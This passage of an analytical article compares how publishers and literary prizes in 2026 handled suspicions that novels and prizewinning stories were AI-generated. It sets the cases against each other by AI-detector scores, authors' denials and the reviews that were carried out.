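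The Atlantic defended its article on Kundizeza by telling NPR that reporting the score was in the public interest, because Pangram had rated his story almost entirely AI-generated and those of all 25 earlier winners human-written. That comparison answers the objection that the detector flags African fiction indiscriminately, but not Wakatama's broader complaint, because it included only winners of an African prize.

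## How publishers and prizes decided similar cases

Between March and July 2026, Hachette cancelled a novel that the AI detector Pangram had reportedly scored at 78%, Simon & Schuster published one that scored 60%, and the Commonwealth Foundation gave its main short story prize to a story that scored 100%. All three authors denied using AI to write their work. Falade's agents faced a similar decision that July, but they had far less time to make it, and the public could not read the manuscript.

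### Readers' complaints about "Shy Girl"

In February 2025 Mia Ballard self-published "Shy Girl", a horror novel about a woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. Hachette's Orbit division bought it that summer, released it in Britain in the autumn and planned an American edition for the following spring. Many people had already read the book by the time Hachette had to decide what to do.

According to The Indian Express' *How reader outrage forced Hachette to yank femgore novel ‘Shy Girl’*, a Reddit user who claimed twelve years' experience as a book editor asked in early 2026 whether ChatGPT had written *Shy Girl*. The user cited its overwrought emotion, weather similes and smells described in threes. Frankie, who reviews books on YouTube, then made a video counting 159 uses of the word "sharp" in 214 pages, often applied to abstractions such as guilt or silence. "Weight" appeared 94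 times and "edge" 84 times. Frankie accepted that people can write badly and repetitively too, but thought so many of these habits together pointed to AI. The video lasted almost three hours and had 1.4 million views by the end of March, according to The Tab's *‘My name is ruined’* (2026).

These counts are more useful than the 18 contrasts and 46 dashes reported in Falade's manuscript, because the length of the text is known and anyone with a copy can check the counts. But neither set of counts has a baseline.

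Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one in March. The decision came a day after The New York Times presented the publisher with evidence of AI use, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Somers (2026) reported in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* that Hachette told the newsletter Publishers Lunch that Orbit had decided "prior to article". Both accounts can be true, because the newspaper showed Hachette its evidence before publishing the article. Hachette also said it had conducted a thorough review, but the reports do not give its start date.

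The industry consultant Thad McIlroy found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had known about the online discussion, since publishers buy self-published books largely because people are talking about them. If he is right, Hachette knew about readers' suspicions for weeks and acted only when a national newspaper was about to print them. McIlroy also complained that Ballard never had a chance to defend herself, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Falade made the same complaint about his agents four months later.

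Ballard said she had not used AI herself, but that a friend who edited the book had done so without telling her. If true, this would support her honesty, but the novel may well contain AI-generated text, and a publisher that wants only human prose would still have a reason to cancel it. Ballard said she was pursuing legal action, which The Tab understood to be against the friend. She was still denying the accusation when The Wall Street Journal surveyed the trade in mid-August.

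In *What Publishers Must Ask Themselves Now*, Schmidt relays an account from the newsletter The Drey Dossier that McIlroy first heard about "Shy Girl" in early February from a newly hired Pangram saleswoman. If so, Pangram, which sells AI detection, was drawing attention to the book weeks before the cancellation. This is a good reason to want a second, independent test, though it does not make the 78% score wrong.

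### Why Simon & Schuster kept "Daggermouth"

H.M. Wolfe's dystopian romance "Daggermouth" also began as a self-published success. Holloway reports in *A Tale of Two Seven-Figure Deals* that it earned Wolfe a seven-figure, two-book deal with Simon & Schuster. On 27 July The Atlantic used the novel as its example in an article about Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of self-published books on Amazon. Pangram had estimated that 60% of the text was AI-generated, and some of the novel's sentences also appeared word for word in other authors' books.

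Schmidt doubts that the matching sentences prove much, because romance novels share so many stock phrases. That is a fair objection when the match is a short phrase about a racing heart. A long, unusual sentence would be harder to explain that way, though one author could have copied it from another without using AI.

Wolfe denied the allegation and said publicly that generative AI has no place in the writing process. Simon & Schuster did not cancel the book, although Arts Lounge NYC reported that Wolfe lost the deal. The publisher's Scarlett Press imprint released the hardcover on 28 July, the day after The Atlantic's article. The book sold more than 31,000 copies in its first week and entered The New York Times hardcover fiction list at number one. Schmidt adds that the publisher has acquired more books from Wolfe.

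In the Journal article that Hindustan Times also ran, a Simon & Schuster spokesperson said that nobody should draw conclusions from detection tools "that have been shown to produce false positives". The spokesperson added that Wolfe wrote the book and that the company stood behind her. The statement does not mention drafts, interviews or any other inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the publisher checked Wolfe's account.

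Chakrabarty suspects a commercial motive. He asked why Simon & Schuster would drop a book that people liked and that was already a huge success. If the hardcover cost $30 and the publisher received half, the first week brought in about $465,000. Printed copies must also have been in shops, or on their way, when The Atlantic's article appeared. The publisher's stated reason could still be true, since detectors do make mistakes, but Hachette could have given the same reason for keeping "Shy Girl".

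### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Literary prizes face different pressures in these decisions because they have no book to sell. On 12 May the British magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize online. The judges had chosen them from 7,806 entries, and at least seven people had read each winning story. One winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old Trinidadian, is about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife.

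Readers objected almost at once. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, ran the story through Pangram and said that a "100% AI generated story" had won the Caribbean prize, worth £2,500. Others then tested the remaining winners, according to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026). Scroll.in reported that Pangram gave John Edward DeMicoli's story 100% and Sharon Aruparayil's 88%. Aruparayil denied using AI. A Pangram researcher said that none of the prize's winning stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written.

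In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, the foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), replied on 19 May that the prize had to operate on "the principle of trust" until someone developed a reliable way to detect AI. All the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI. Farook also refused to put stories through AI checkers, because the prize is for unpublished work and uploading it would raise questions of consent and ownership. This is a strong argument against scanning thousands of private entries, but it is much weaker for the five winning stories, which were already on Granta's website and which readers had copied and tested.

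Granta was more doubtful. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), pointed out in *Rausing Statement* that its editors had no say in choosing the winners or the jury. She had asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had generated Nazir's story, and it answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", although a few passages did not fit the pattern. Critics mocked Rausing for consulting a general chatbot, and she gave no error rate for it. Rowe's *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story* presents the chatbot's words as the conclusion of Granta's own review, which gives them more authority.

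Books+Publishing's *Granta terminates relationship with Commonwealth Foundation, ends publishing partnerships after AI controversy* (2026) reported that the magazine left the stories online "until definite evidence comes to light", but ended its relationship with the foundation in June. The decision affected what Granta would publish in future, but the magazine could not take the prize from Nazir. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reported that the Trinidadian novelist Kevin Jared Hosein, a former regional winner, was angry that the foundation stood by Nazir and that Granta kept the suspected stories on its site.

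On 22 June, after a month-long review, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that AI had not been used to write the winning stories. The foundation had questioned all five writers about their creative process, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. It did not use an AI detector. Eight days later it named Nazir the overall winner, which made his prize £5,000.

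Nazir said a chronic illness makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates almost everything into his phone and then edits it lightly. He went through six or seven drafts, refining each line before moving on, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The reviewers needed to talk to him because dictated text may enter a file in blocks, much as pasted text does, and an examiner who didn't know his method could easily misread the file's history.

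However, the foundation was reviewing a choice made by its own judges, and its statement does not mention an outside examiner. Because it has not published the drafts, others have to trust its reading of them. It still stands by the result but has delayed opening the next prize until January 2027 to review its entry rules, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

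### An outside examiner at the Caine Prize

The Caine Prize also faced a case of suspected AI use in October, after The Atlantic published an article about Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter". According to Mutsaka, Pangram had labelled all of the story AI-generated except an excerpt from another writer's poem.

The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. They also had an independent digital forensics investigator analyse the metadata of his drafts (Fleming, 2026, *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*). Briefly News reported that they also looked at emails and spoke to the poet whose work had inspired the story. They gave no weight to Pangram or similar tools.

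On 11 November the prize confirmed Kundizeza as the winner after finding "no evidence" of generative AI, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026). Wakatama, the prize's chair, also said the story was human-written. That claim needs more support than a finding of no evidence, because clean metadata cannot rule out text that somebody typed in from another screen. The emails and interviews could supply some of that support, and an outside investigator had no reason to protect the judges.

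The review took about a month. Kundizeza said it was the only part of the ordeal he could accept, because the people asking the questions understood literature.

### Apex removes a story on suspicion

Apex Magazine, which publishes science fiction and horror, learned that people suspected the author of "Vigil of the Tenth Air", a story in its issue 153, of using AI. After a "careful review", the magazine decided to remove the story from its website and send readers a free corrected issue. Apex Book Company's *AI Statement* describes the story only as "suspected of being written with AI assistance". In the statement, the company does not claim to have proof, explain what the review found, or give the author's side.

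Apex will not use AI detectors or ask authors for notes, outlines or early drafts. If suspicion arises after publication, it plans to talk to the author. This spares writers intrusive demands but leaves editors little to judge by except the prose and the conversation. An innocent author whose style looks suspicious would have to persuade them without being asked for the records most likely to help.

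Editors who compare submissions can notice patterns that no single manuscript would show. Apex also took a story by "Irene W. Collins" off an anthology's shortlist after other magazines had removed work under that name. Solarpunk Magazine's *We Unknowingly Published AI Slop and We're Taking Accountability* reports that editors in the genre had gathered substantial evidence that Collins and another contributor, "Bella Chacha", were the same person and used generative AI. Solarpunk had printed both in one issue. The magazine acknowledged that writers may use several pen names honestly, but objected that this author had hidden the connection.

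Translunar Travelers Lounge, another small magazine, expects to get some decisions wrong. *TTL's Statement on AI Generated Stories* (2026) warns that editors are especially likely to misidentify translations and work by previously unpublished, non-Western or second-language writers as AI-generated.

### A Goncourt winner who admitted using AI

The Goncourt Academy, which awards France's best-known literary prize, dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel in September because it thought AI had probably written much of the book. On 3 November it gave the prize to Philippe Jaenada, who said on the radio the next day that he had used AI three times for his winning book.

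According to AFP's *France's top literary prize winner defends 'playful' use of AI* (2026), Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada used AI for research, asked chatbots a question and got absurdly precise, contradictory answers, and hid one ten-word AI-generated sentence in his novel as a game. On the day of the award, he told the jury which sentence it was, Infobae's *Philippe Jaenada ganó el Premio Goncourt* (2026) reported. Some people online saw a racial double standard in his treatment, according to UNN's *Goncourt Prize winner admits using AI in novel* (2026).

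A ten-word joke is very different from a novel that a model mostly wrote. Jaenada had also specified each use of AI, so the jury did not have to guess how much of the prose was his. The academy now plans to require that humans write the books it considers. Unless the rule allows small exceptions, it might exclude Jaenada's book.

### What explains the different decisions

| Work | Source of the suspicion | Pangram's reported score | Author's reply | Decision |
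|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shy Girl" | Readers, then The New York Times | 78% | A friend used AI without her knowledge | Hachette cancelled it |
| "Daggermouth" | Chakrabarty's study and The Atlantic | 60% | Denial | Simon & Schuster published it |
| "The Serpent in the Grove" | Readers online | 100% | Denial | The foundation gave it the overall prize |
| "The Blue Fighter" | The Atlantic | Nearly all of it | Denial | The Caine Prize confirmed it as winner |
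| "Vigil of the Tenth Air" | Not stated | None published | Not stated | Apex removed it |
| "Call Me, I'll Hide the Body" | An editor considering the manuscript | 97% | AI for research only | His agents withdrew it |

Pangram's scores do not explain these decisions. Two of the highest scores belong to prizewinners, and the prize organisers disregarded detectors. Simon & Schuster kept the novel with the lowest score of the three, 60%, but its stated reason was that such scores are unreliable.

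Being on sale already gives a work some protection against cancellation, but Hachette still withdrew "Shy Girl" from British shops. The American edition of "Shy Girl" was at least a few weeks away, while "Daggermouth" was due out the next day. Cancelling a book becomes more expensive as the publisher prints, ships and advertises it. Cancelling costs an online magazine very little at any stage, which may be why Apex could act on suspicion.

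Wolfe and Falade both had seven-figure deals, with opposite results, so the size of the deal does not explain the outcomes either. A publisher can accept more doubt about a likely best-seller than about a book with uncertain sales. Simon & Schuster knew that "Daggermouth" had an audience and could expect large sales within days. Minotaur had agreed to pay for a book that the public had not read and that would not earn anything until 2028.

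Press attention had more effect on when people acted than on what they decided. Hachette cancelled a day after The New York Times approached it, and the Caine Prize opened its review within days of The Atlantic's article. By Falade's account, he lost his agents only hours after a journalist asked questions. But Simon & Schuster released "Daggermouth" a day after a national magazine questioned it.

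Whether the author admitted any use of AI seems to matter more. Wolfe, Nazir and Kundizeza denied using AI in their writing, and all three kept their deals or prizes. Ballard conceded that AI had affected her text, Falade admitted using it for research, and both lost deals. Five cases are too few to prove a rule. Hachette may also have made its decision before it heard about Ballard's friend, and nobody has reported when Falade first mentioned using AI for research to his agents.

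If the pattern is real, it encourages authors to hide their use of AI, because a writer who admits looking up chemicals with a chatbot may end up worse off than one who used it to write a chapter and denies it. Jaenada's case suggests that a precise disclosure can be safe, but he had a long career and a publisher behind his finished book. A debut novelist in the middle of an auction has neither.

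Each organisation's decision matched its interests. A prize that strips its winner of an award admits that its judges were fooled, so it has a reason to believe the author. A publisher with a best-seller has a financial reason to believe its author. An agent's living depends on editors' trust, which is a reason to stop vouching for a writer early. These interests don't show that anyone acted dishonestly, but they are why an outside examiner, like the Caine Prize's, makes a decision easier to believe.

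Publishers had no common policy that might have overridden these interests. An executive at one of the five largest publishers told the Journal that the company had decided against adding AI terms to its contracts because the situation was changing so fast. The executive also said that norms differed between imprints and even between editors. The outcome for an author could therefore depend on which editor bought the book.

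### What was unusual about Falade's case

The public could read the other works in the table. Anyone who doubted Frankie's count of "sharp" in "Shy Girl" could check the book, and anyone who disagreed with Mollick about Nazir's story could read it on Granta's website. But Falade's manuscript had gone only to editors, agents and people in film and television, so everyone else had to argue from a percentage, some punctuation counts and a few adjectives.

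This secrecy meant that nobody could make a three-hour video about Falade's sentences, but it also left him without readers who could defend him. After the accusation against Kundizeza, the linguist Nhlandla Duba read "The Blue Fighter" and said it sounded human, and Wolfe had tens of thousands of buyers. Most of the people who had read and admired Falade's novel were bidders who would have embarrassed themselves by speaking up, and the agents who had praised it most warmly withdrew it.

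The Commonwealth Foundation's objection to AI checkers also applies fully to Falade's novel, because the manuscript was unpublished when someone ran it through Pangram. Readers tested Nazir's story after Granta had published it.

Even more unusually, Falade's own agents told the publishers that they could not stand behind the book. In the other cases, a reader, researcher or journalist made the accusation, and the publisher or prize decided how to respond. An agent would normally have spoken for the author at that point. Most editors would take such a statement from an agent more seriously than a complaint from a stranger on Reddit.

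Falade's agency also decided much faster. About two months passed between the first prominent complaints about "Shy Girl" and its cancellation, and the two prize reviews each took about a month. An editor had raised doubts about Falade earlier in July, but by his account only about six hours passed between the rumours and his agency's decision to drop him. The timing may have made the agents more nervous. The Atlantic had published its article about "Daggermouth" two days before, and Schmidt recalled in the Substack discussion that it was still fresh when she heard about Falade. There is no evidence that the article influenced Gerald or Hodgman, but an agency facing an AI rumour that week could expect interest from reporters.

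Some retellings confuse who acted. Holloway, for example, writes that Falade's publishers felt they could no longer substantiate the book, but his agents said this. Hachette and Simon & Schuster each had to take a public position on their authors, while Macmillan could simply say that the agent had withdrawn the manuscript. Macmillan has never said whether it believed Falade.
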